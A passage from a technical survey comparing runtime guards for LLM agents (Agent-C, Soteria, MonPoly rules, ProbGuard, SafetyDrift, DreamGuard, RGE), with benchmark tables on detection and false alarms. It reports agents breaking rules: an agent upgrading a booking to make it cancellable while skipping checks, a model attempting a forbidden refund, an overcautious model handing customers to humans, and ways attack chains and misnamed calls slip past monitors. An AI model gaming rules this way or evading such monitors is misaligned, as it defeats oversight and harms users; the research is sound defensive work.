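A stateless check, which judges each action without regard to earlier ones, can stop a harmful sequence only by banning one of its steps everywhere. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one it implies, but may block harmless runs, and that the strictest policy blocks everything. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed AgentDojo's banking runs, a rule that in effect flagged every financial action raised alarms in 11 of 25 harmless runs and still missed about a fifth of the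 successful attacks.

Scoring individual steps more finely also has limits. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* tested nine step-level measures, including a model's uncertainty, on runs that used only legitimate tools but departed from the user's task. The best measure had an AUC of 73.49%. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 50% is chance. When a language model scored how far each run had departed from the authorised role, goal and evidence, the AUC was above 97% with all three models tested. Those scores were made after the runs had finished, so they show that the runs contain the information, but not that a guard could use it in time.

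Step checks also raise more false alarms as runs get longer. If a guard wrongly flags each harmless step with probability *f*, and the *n* steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in the run is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a guard has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of 50 harmless steps is about 39%. The table compares the 1% rate with the two Anthropic published for auto mode's classifier.

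| False-positive rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (auto mode, both stages) | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 8.5% (auto mode, first stage alone) | 59% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the probability of at least one false alarm below 5% over 50 harmless steps, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 1,000. The same limit applies to rules that consider earlier steps, so using that history helps only if it lets them flag fewer harmless steps.

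Xu derives a formula of the same form for a guard that compares several parts of an answer across two runs. Comparing only the field the user asked about caught 1.4% of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the answer. Comparing the whole answer caught 90.4% of them but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers.

Real steps are rarely independent. Dependence changes how false alarms are distributed across runs, but not the average number per run, which is *n* × *f*, or 0.5 in the 50-step example. If one run in 100 has a false alarm at every step and the others have none, the probability that a run has at least one is only 1%. If no run ever has more than one, it is 50%.

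Alarms tend to cluster when something in a run makes many of its steps look suspicious, as planted instructions did in Mou and colleagues' tests. The type of work also affects how alarms are distributed. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.2% per step for half of all runs and 1.8% for the other half, which keeps the average at 1%. Over 50 steps, the overall probability of at least one false alarm falls from 39% to 35%, but it is about 10% for the first group and 60% for the second. People whose ordinary work looks risky would get most of the interruptions.

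## Can rules about past actions catch a harmful sequence?

A history rule checks an action against what happened earlier in the run. Such a rule could distinguish the two banking runs if the guard had recorded where each account number came from. Many history rules are simpler and only require one call to come before another.

### Authentication before order details

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a guard that enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. The paper's main example is an online shop whose agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. A customer asks to return a camera and gives her order number. In a test with DynaGuard, a fine-tuned guard model that reads the policy in English, the agent immediately retrieved the order and disclosed its details without confirming the customer's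 identity.

Agent-C has a `before` rule for such cases. Here the rule applies whenever the agent proposes `get_order_details`, and it requires an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` that meets three conditions:

- The lookup found a customer.
- That customer owns the order.
- The order exists.

To evaluate rules about past actions, Agent-C records each call in the run: the tool's name, arguments and output, and any relevant facts from the shop's database as they stood just before the call. It gets those facts through read-only functions that the tool's developers supply.

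A program then translates the rule into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists". With the check that the order exists left out for brevity, the rule for an order *o* is:

∀*t* [ details(*t*, *o*) → ∃*t*′ < *t* ( lookup(*t*′) ∧ output(*t*′) = owner(*o*) ) ]

In words, the agent may fetch the details of order *o* at step *t* only if a customer lookup at an earlier step *t*′ returned the order's owner.

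When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it provisionally to the record and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a solver. Z3 searches for a way to continue the run that satisfies every rule. For Sofia Li's request, the check works like this:

1. The agent proposes `get_order_details`, and the record contains no lookup. The missing lookup would have to lie in the past, so no continuation can satisfy the rule. Agent-C rejects the call.
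2. The agent's model generates a different call, `find_user_id_by_email`. No rule stands in its way, so it runs and returns Sofia Li's customer number.
3. The agent proposes `get_order_details` again. The record now contains a lookup that returned the order's owner, so the call runs.

Some rules require a later action, so Z3 checks possible continuations. If every opened file must later be closed, the agent may open one because it can still close it. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of test for household robots, where one rule required the robot to close a fridge after opening it. Agent-C checks the rules again when the agent tries to finish. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error, but Agent-C can't make the agent close it.

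Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a valid continuation, so it also rejects the call if Z3 reaches its two-minute time limit. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C accepts keeps the record in line with the rules. The proof assumes that no other process changes the database while the agent is working, which may not hold in a busy shop.

### How Agent-C replaces a rejected call

Most guards refuse a call and wait for the agent's next proposal, but Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing the call. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. With an open model, Agent-C can access these probabilities, so it can discard the rejected call, go back to the point where the model chose the tool's name, and sample again with a penalty on the choice that failed.

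Commercial model providers don't expose all of these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt, which may produce a different call. With either method, Agent-C stops after a fixed number of failed attempts and adds an error message to the model's next input.

The finer control helps the agent complete somewhat more tasks. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C could go back within a call and 36.5% when it had to send the prompt again. Conformance was 100% in both cases.

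### Agent-C's results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the share in which it also completed the task, so a guard can raise utility just by preventing violations in runs that would have completed the task anyway. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest open model they tested.

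| Guard | Retail: conformance / utility | Airline: conformance / utility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% / 53.3% | 100% / 35.8% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% / 37.4% | 79.3% / 38.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% / 9.6% | 69.4% / 17.0% |
| None | 37.7% / 25.5% | 35.3% / 17.3% |

AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C on the airline tasks, even though it allowed violations in a fifth of the runs. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's language themselves, and their version failed to enforce some restrictions on cancelling flights. AgentSpec's predicates can read the run so far, and Kekatos and colleagues point out that a determined programmer could do more with it than published tests show. The comparison therefore tests this set of AgentSpec rules more than it tests what AgentSpec can express.

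In the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives these results for two commercial models:

| Model | Conformance, without and with Agent-C | Utility, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 66.1% → 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 61.0% → 64.3% |

The conformance figures also include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. In one, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions forbade it. Agent-C compared the proposed payment method with the one stored for the order and rejected the call. Without a guard, Claude carried out the forbidden request in 5 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any adversarial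 task.

### Conformance to the rules as written

Like LeanGuard's count of forbidden calls, the 100% follows from the design and doesn't show that the rules match the shop's policy. For example, the authentication rule printed in the paper accepts only a lookup by email, but the policy also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also translated the retail policy into Agent-C rules. Its rules differed from the hand-written ones and included extra checks, but both sets produced 100% conformance and the same utility with Qwen3-8B. These results therefore can't show which set is closer to the policy.

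The record can be wrong too. Some τ-bench actions need the customer's explicit consent, which exists only in the conversation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, that only enters the consent in Agent-C's record. An agent that misread a reply, or never asked, could call this tool and satisfy the rule. *MENTOR* (2026) describes another guard with rules about the order of calls. That guard uses a language model to label conversational text at run time, so a labelling error can change its verdict.

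Kamath and colleagues warn that combined `before` rules can be stricter than the sequence they were meant to require. This can happen even when each rule is written correctly. Suppose a shop wants the agent to authenticate the customer and then look up the order before it issues a refund. It might write two `before` rules, one requiring authentication before the lookup and one requiring the lookup before the refund. But the first rule also blocks unauthenticated lookups when nobody wants a refund, such as when a warehouse worker checks a parcel.

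### Soteria checks the plan before the first call

A guard that checks one call at a time may catch a problem only after earlier actions have left the agent with no permitted way to finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a complete plan before acting, in the form of a small program that sets out which tools to call, in what order, and which branch to take depending on the results.

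In their example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The agent must check that none of the flights has been flown, and suppose that the airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. Soteria goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if that is at most 24 hours.
2. Dafny, a program that verifies other programs, examines every path through the plan. It checks that each tool would get valid arguments, that the plan has no dead ends, and that every path satisfies the rules. Here it finds a path that cancels without checking for flown flights.
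3. Soteria returns the error to the model, which adds the missing check. The model has up to eight retries. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the one that passed the most checks.
4. The agent starts work with the plan as a guide. Before each call, a monitor compares the call and the record of the run with the rules, and blocks the call if it would break one.

By default, the agent may depart from the plan as long as it follows the rules. If the customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up even though the plan doesn't mention it. In a strict mode for high-stakes work, Soteria blocks every call the plan doesn't allow at that point, including this harmless lookup. The results below come from the default mode.

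Verifying the plan helps enforce rules about later steps. For example, one rule for file-handling tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A guard that only approves or blocks calls can't force the agent to do this, but Soteria can reject a plan that leaves out the read after the write. Soteria also checks for unmet requirements at the end of the task.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with AgentSpec, an LLM judge, another rule-based monitor and no guard. They ran four models on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and documents. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

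| Model | Airline: Soteria / best alternative | Retail: Soteria / best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria / best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

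Soteria had no violations in any of these runs, while the alternatives reached at most 93% conformance. Much of its advantage on retail tasks came from getting overly cautious agents to act. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed for an exchange or return and then transferred the customer to a human. When it had a plan that named the next action, it went ahead with the exchange or return.

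The monitor, not the verified plan, eliminated the violations. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, an unverified plan gave 44% success and 13 violations. Verifying the plan gave 46% success and 10 violations, and building it from reusable parts gave 50% and 12. Adding the monitor raised success to 60% and removed all the violations. He et al. didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it isn't clear how much the plan contributes to the 60%.

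Soteria's lead over AgentSpec is also less certain than it looks in the table, because each figure comes from one attempt per task. In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. On Toolathlon, Soteria's success rate was higher mainly because the other agents broke rules. Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard completed 30.2% of those tasks if violations are ignored, compared with 18.6% with Soteria.

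Soteria's perfect conformance is also measured only against the encoded rules. He and colleagues wrote 98 rules with a model's help and checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. When they audited the results, they still found and corrected rules that were missing or wrongly encoded.

A sequence of actions can get around a sensible rule. In one airline run without a guard, GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one to business class, which made that reservation eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking for flown flights. The run got full marks on the benchmark because both reservations ended up cancelled. He et al. count both the missing check and the upgrade as violations. Soteria's monitor blocks a cancellation until the agent has checked for flown flights. The upgrade is harder to catch because the cancellation rule accepts any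 business-class reservation, including one that the agent has just upgraded and looked up again. Someone would have to foresee this trick and write a rule about recent upgrades to block it.

### Five general rules, replayed over recorded attacks

Agent-C and Soteria rely on rules written for one airline or one shop. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether a few general rules could catch harmful sequences in many settings. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The first rule is:

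□ ∀*a* ( destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*) )

The square means "at every step", ∀*a* means "for every action *a*", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". Under this rule, someone must approve every destructive action before the agent takes it. The other four rules require earlier approval for switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, and operating a device or changing a setting.

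The test replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against such formulas. No agent was running, so the test shows when the rules would have raised an alarm but not how an agent would have responded to being blocked. The AgentDojo recordings come from GPT-4o without any defence. STAC is a collection of attacks that build up a harmful result from calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains safe and unsafe agent records from many fields.

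| Recordings | Number | Share the rules flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 270 | 16.3% |

The R-Judge figures are low because most of the harm there is in what the agent writes, such as unsafe advice or private information, rather than in which tools it calls. On STAC, an independently written monitor and a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has been formally proved correct each flagged 347 chains. The misses and false alarms therefore come from the rules and the recordings, not from faults in the software.

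General history rules caught about 70% of attacks on two benchmarks, but the AgentDojo result doesn't show that checking the history helps. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the part of each rule that checks the history never changed a verdict. A rule to block a payment unless someone had approved it, for example, blocked every payment. A list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts without any logic or memory.

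In banking, where both attacks and ordinary tasks involve payments, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 19 of the 24 harmless runs. In the travel setting, where the agent rarely moves money or sends data out, they flagged 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules with this many false alarms could select runs for human review but shouldn't block actions.

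Even sorting tools by type caused errors. A script classified each tool by keywords in its name, and one keyword for approvals was `ack`, short for "acknowledge". Because `ack` also matched `invite_user_to_slack`, inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. This affected 595 calls. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a similar fault, the share of AgentDojo attacks flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected script matched their hand classification for 47 of 54 tools.

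A call can also have the right name without being an approval. In one STAC chain, the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted something. The monitor counted the first call as approval and raised no alarm, although every chain in STAC is an attack.

### How early the alarms came

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call, and no rule raised an alarm in the remaining 29.9%. The early alarms came a median of one call before the harmful one.

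A guard that checks calls before they run can also stop an attack at its last step, so both groups count as preventable. The rules flagged actions by type, so some early alarms may have come from a legitimate payment or email before the harmful call rather than from the attack itself. Blocking that action would have interrupted the user's work as well as the attack.

On STAC, only 11.8% of the chains set off an alarm before the final step, and 61.5% did so at that step. This is expected, since the earlier calls in these attacks look harmless.

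### Where the payee came from

Kekatos and colleagues then replaced the general payment rule with one that makes real use of the history. It flags a transfer to payee *p* unless *p* appeared earlier in the run as the sender or recipient in account data:

□ ∀*p* ( transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*) )

Of the transfers in the two banking runs, this rule allows the legitimate one and flags the other, because only the supplier's account number appears in the list of past payments.

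They wrote a similar rule for office work that flags an email if the address has never appeared as a contact or participant. Each row below compares a general rule with its replacement.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any email or other export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
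| Office: email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule nearly halves false alarms in banking but lowers detection by about nine percentage points. The sample has only 25 harmless banking runs, so 24% is 6 runs. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. Across the 22 models whose runs AgentDojo publishes, the payee rule reduced false alarms for 20 and left them unchanged for the other two.

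The remaining false alarms are legitimate payments to people the account has never dealt with, such as a new supplier. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when their banking policy blocked payment of a legitimate bill. The system could ask the user to confirm each new payee, but the guard would then need a reliable record of the confirmation.

Refining one rule also achieves less when cruder rules remain active. With both replacements and the other general rules active, the share of harmless banking and office runs with at least one alarm fell only from 40.8% to 32.4%, because many of those runs still triggered another rule. Detection barely changed, from 80.6% to 79.6%.

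### Accepting only answers to the agent's own lookups

A history is unreliable if outsiders can write to it, so a provenance rule has to check who supplied each entry as well as what the entry contains.

Kekatos and colleagues tested a remedy in which the guard trusts a value, such as an account number, only if the agent called a lookup tool and the tool's response contained that value. Appearing in a message does not make the number trusted, however much the message resembles account data. In the banking example, the guard would accept the supplier's number because the agent requested the payment history and the bank's system returned the number in it.

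This change stopped every attempt to mislead the provenance rules in the tests, and the rules still flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before. But if an attacker controls the tool that answers a lookup, or can make the record show a lookup that the agent never made, the rules will accept false values.

The weaker and stronger versions of the rule behave identically on recordings in which nobody tampers with the history. A company that tests its guard only on such recordings could not tell that it had installed the weaker version.

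Kekatos and colleagues propose three more requirements for payments:

- A trusted contact must have been on file before the session began.
- An approval must name the exact payee and amount.
- A payment to a new payee needs explicit confirmation from the user.

They couldn't test these, because the recordings lack the necessary information.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Kekatos and colleagues counted how often the three attack benchmarks record the facts that history rules use. The percentages are shares of runs or records.

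| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object the action affects | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Time of each event | None | None | None |
| State before and after an action | None | None | None |
| Whether an action can be undone | None | None | None |

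These recordings don't include times, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "no more than two commands to a device within six hours". MonPoly gave the right verdicts on the logs that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves. This confirms that temporal logic can express time limits, but not that such rules catch many real attacks. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second, so speed is not an obstacle.

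AgentDojo has no approvals because the user sends only one message per run, to set the task, and never gets a chance to respond to what the agent proposes. STAC's users send an average of 2.6 messages per run, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. The attacks are designed to reach that step without going back to the user.

In the τ-bench recordings, by contrast, customers send about seven messages per run, and the policies require the agent to get confirmation before changing anything. Of 1,980 runs, 52.5% contain a message in which the customer gives permission before the agent makes a change, so approvals can be recorded when the test includes a user who can give them. But τ-bench measures whether agents complete their tasks and has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks an approval rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues consider a benchmark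 with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attack labels the most useful addition to the field.

They also propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. The examples here show the kind of rule each group would support.

| Fields | Example of a rule that needs them |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Consent must be less than 24 hours old |
| `session_id` | The payee must have been on file before this session |
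| `actor`, `tool`, `action`, `object` | This agent may not delete this file |
| `recipient`, `source`, `trust_domain` | The payee must come from a trusted lookup |
| `approval_id` | The user must have approved this payment |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The agent may cancel an order only while it is pending |

Today's benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. Kekatos and colleagues argue that the other fields would be easy to add, because the harness has the information when the agent calls a tool. A record with those fields would also help a company enforce rules about its own agents' past actions.

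An earlier approval may not authorise what an agent is about to do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval was valid when given, but the facts behind it changed before the agent acted. A rule that only checks for an earlier approval would allow the actions in all 17 cases. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the authorisation when the action takes effect, at which point the guard can compare the authorisation with the exact change the agent is about to make.

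## Can a learned guard foresee harm early enough to stop it?

A history rule blocks a forbidden action when the agent proposes it. That is early enough for a payment, which does no harm until the money leaves. It may be too late for a car that is already too close to the one in front, or for a household robot that has walked away from a lit stove. Some learned guards therefore estimate whether a run is likely to end in harm and step in sooner. This is difficult because many runs that look risky halfway through would have ended well.

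### How ProbGuard computes the chance of staying safe

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, predict harm from how often things happened in past runs. ProbGuard comes from the team behind AgentSpec and appeared at ASE, a software engineering conference, in October 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark the unsafe states.
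2. The agent performs its tasks many times while a program records the sequence of states.
3. The program counts how often each state followed each other state. In one household task, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%.
4. During a new run, the guard computes the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold.

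The table of probabilities from step 3 is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Some possible transitions, such as those leading to rare accidents, never occur in the recorded runs and would get a probability of zero. To prevent this, the program by default adds one to the count of every transition the experts consider possible.

Here is an invented example. The stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. From there, the task ends safely with probability 0.7, and the robot leaves with probability 0.3. Once away, it returns with probability 0.6, and a fire starts with probability 0.4. Let *K* be the chance of staying safe from the kitchen and *A* the chance from elsewhere:

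*K* = 0.7 + 0.3*A*

*A* = 0.6*K*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *K* = 0.7 + 0.18*K*, so *K* is about 0.85 and *A* about 0.51. With a threshold of 0.6, the guard does not intervene while the robot is in the kitchen, but it does as soon as the robot walks out, before any fire starts. With a threshold of 0.9, it would intervene whenever the stove was on, and with 0.5 it would do nothing until the fire had started.

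Without a guard, about 15% of these runs end in a fire. A guard that ends the run whenever the robot leaves prevents all the fires, but it ends 30% of all runs, and about half of those would have finished safely. Completed tasks fall from 85% to 70%.

### ProbGuard's driving and household tests

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven driving scenarios that end in a collision or a broken traffic law, and also counted its false alarms on safe drives. The car ran on Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios.

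| Threshold | Warning time: shortest / median / longest | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 / 6.22 / 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 / 9.33 / 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 / 15.84 / 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the guard also flagged every safe drive, so it is weak evidence that the guard can foresee harm. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. One came 0.01 seconds ahead, too late to be useful because the check itself takes about 0.1 seconds. The experiment measured only the warnings, not whether the car could have used them to avoid a crash.

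The household test shows the drawbacks of intervening. A robot controlled by gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, attempted tasks from SafeAgentBench. In stop mode, ProbGuard ends the run when the chance of staying safe falls below the threshold. In reflect mode, it instead adds a warning to the model's prompt, giving the rule at risk, the current state and the estimated probability. The model then chooses what to do next.

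| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, threshold 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, threshold 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, threshold 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Reflect, threshold 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest stop setting nearly eliminates unsafe runs, but the robot completes only about one task in ten. Reflect mode offers a better trade-off: the robot completes about as many tasks as under the loosest stop setting, with half as many unsafe runs. But reflect mode depends on the model acting on the warning, and one run in seven is still unsafe.

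### Expert-chosen states and representative runs

ProbGuard can only predict harm that its states describe. In the two banking runs from AgentDojo, the agent makes the same calls, so both runs would pass through the same states unless an expert had added a fact such as "the payee came from an account lookup". The states also have to include any relevant history. ProbGuard gives the same probability to a robot that has already forgotten the stove twice as to one that has just left for the first time, unless a fact records the difference. Describing the states took 200 to 250 lines of code for each of the two fields.

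The recorded runs have to resemble the ones the guard will monitor. A company that changes its agent's model would need new recordings, because the old frequencies describe how the previous model behaved. Ordinary runs also contain little evidence of what an agent does after a prompt injection.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario. They calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Driving would need 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker form of the guarantee. Either guarantee would cover only errors from having too few runs, not those from a poor choice of states.

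### A similar forecast for data leaks

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies Markov chains to agents that work with files, code and email. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this state into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, reading a password raises the level, and making an irreversible network request afterwards counts as a violation.

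This chain has no state for a task that has ended safely, so the probability of an eventual violation is 100% from every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore calculate the probability of a violation within the next five steps. This probability depends heavily on the type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance is below 5% from any level.

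On 72 test runs, the guard detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. An LLM judge that looked at one step at a time detected 52.6%, with a false-positive rate of 38.2%.

The type of task could account for nearly all of that success. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A guard that flagged every communication and data-handling run before the agent acted would catch 97% of the violations and wrongly flag 12% of the runs without one. The labels contribute to this pattern because they come mostly from rules about which tools and files the agent used, and those rules can't detect whether the agent removed the private details before sending an email.

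### DreamGuard learns its own states

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replace the experts' list of facts with a state that the guard learns. An existing language model with 4 billion parameters converts each observation and proposed action into a list of numbers. A much smaller network maintains a summary of the run, which stays the same size however long the run gets. Before each action, the guard does the following:

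1. It updates the summary with the latest observation.
2. It predicts what the summary would be after the proposed action.
3. From this prediction, it computes an immediate-hazard score, for harm the action would do at once, and an accumulated-risk score, for harm the run is building towards.
4. It combines the immediate-hazard score *p*₁ with two averages of the accumulated-risk scores: *p*₂, which gives recent steps more weight, and *p*₃, which covers only the last few steps.

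The combined score is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*p*₁)(1 − *w*₂*p*₂)(1 − *w*₃*p*₃)

where the *w*s are weights. One high score is enough to raise *S*, but several moderate ones also add up. With all weights at 1, three scores of 0.3 give an *S* of about 0.66. The guard blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score alone crosses its threshold, and holds it if *S* crosses another.

The network first learns to predict what the agent will observe next, then learns the two scores from labelled runs. The target for accumulated risk is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps.

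Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using whole runs, which accounts for false alarms building up over many steps. They take the highest score in each harmless calibration run and choose a threshold that only a set share of these maxima exceed. With 99 harmless runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest maximum. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found a simple threshold of this kind competitive with more elaborate statistical tests, though they monitored written answers, not tool calls.

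DreamGuard's training and calibration data come only from SafetyDrift. Lin and colleagues tested it on other SafetyDrift runs and on AgentDojo, ASB and ASSE-Security, a collection of agent records that includes data leaks and unauthorized access. They compared it with other guards, including GuardAgent, Llama Guard 4 and three built for agents: PolicyGuard, AgentDoG-1.5 and TRACES, which also tracks how risk develops over a run. Each cell gives the share of harmful runs the guard flagged, then its false-positive rate.

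| Guard | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | ASB | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 96.3% / 3.7% | 76.9% / 29.4% | 74.2% / 13.6% | 77.2% / 9.8% |
| TRACES | 96.3% / 33.3% | 35.0% / 20.0% | 16.2% / 21.8% | 72.8% / 36.1% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 55.6% / 59.3% | 76.6% / 19.6% | 25.3% / 1.9% | 37.0% / 0.9% |
| PolicyGuard | 22.2% / 66.7% | 36.8% / 24.7% | 54.4% / 1.9% | 85.1% / 32.5% |
| GuardAgent | 88.9% / 66.7% | 57.8% / 30.6% | 45.7% / 3.5% | 44.3% / 22.2% |
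| Llama Guard 4 | 40.7% / 77.8% | 67.4% / 6.3% | 16.3% / 0.0% | 42.7% / 1.2% |

DreamGuard does well on all four benchmarks and takes about 25 milliseconds per call, compared with several seconds for GuardAgent. But its false-positive rate rises from 3.7% on the benchmark it trained on to 29.4% on AgentDojo, where AgentDoG-1.5 caught as many attacks with fewer false alarms. DreamGuard's limit on false alarms holds only for runs like those in the calibration set, so a company would have to recalibrate the guard on its own harmless runs.

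The SafetyDrift result is the least convincing. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test had 27 harmful and 27 harmless runs, and that DreamGuard missed one harmful run and flagged one harmless one. Most runs in that dataset can also be classified correctly from the type of task alone. DreamGuard raised its alarms there an average of 3.6 steps before the hazardous action, even though its training targets were zero for any step more than three steps before such an action. It may have learned to recognise risky tasks rather than how risk develops.

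DreamGuard gave much less advance warning on the other benchmarks. It flagged 77.2% of harmful ASSE-Security runs at some point but only 34.8% before the hazardous step. The remaining alarms came either at that step, when a guard can still block the action, or after it.

Lin and colleagues also tested the guards on a working agent, GPT-5.1 with simulated tools, in 48 harmful and 52 harmless cases. Without a guard, 9 of the harmful cases ended safely and the agent completed 49 of the harmless ones. With DreamGuard, 35 harmful cases ended safely and the agent completed 47 harmless ones. TS-Guard, the model that Mou and colleagues trained to judge tool calls, did nearly as well, with 32 and 47. Even with DreamGuard, 13 of the 48 harmful cases ended badly.

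### Measuring drift from the user's task

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* presents a guard called RGE, which estimates how far a run has departed from what the user authorised. Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires and what evidence would show that each requirement has been met. After each step, the model fills in a fixed form about it, with entries such as whether the step fits the agent's role and whether it widens the scope of the task. Ordinary code turns the form into three deviation scores, for role, goal and evidence, and combines them into one score *u* for the step. The accumulated score *s* at step *t* is

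*s*ₜ = 0.85*s*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

By default, the guard raises an alarm when *s* reaches 0.65. In one run, an agent had to turn a computer's volume up to the maximum. It finished at step 4 but kept going with plausible-looking checks. Step 5 scored 0.47, which was too low for an alarm. Step 6 scored 0.38, but this brought the accumulated score *s* to 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38, or about 0.78, so the guard raised an alarm.

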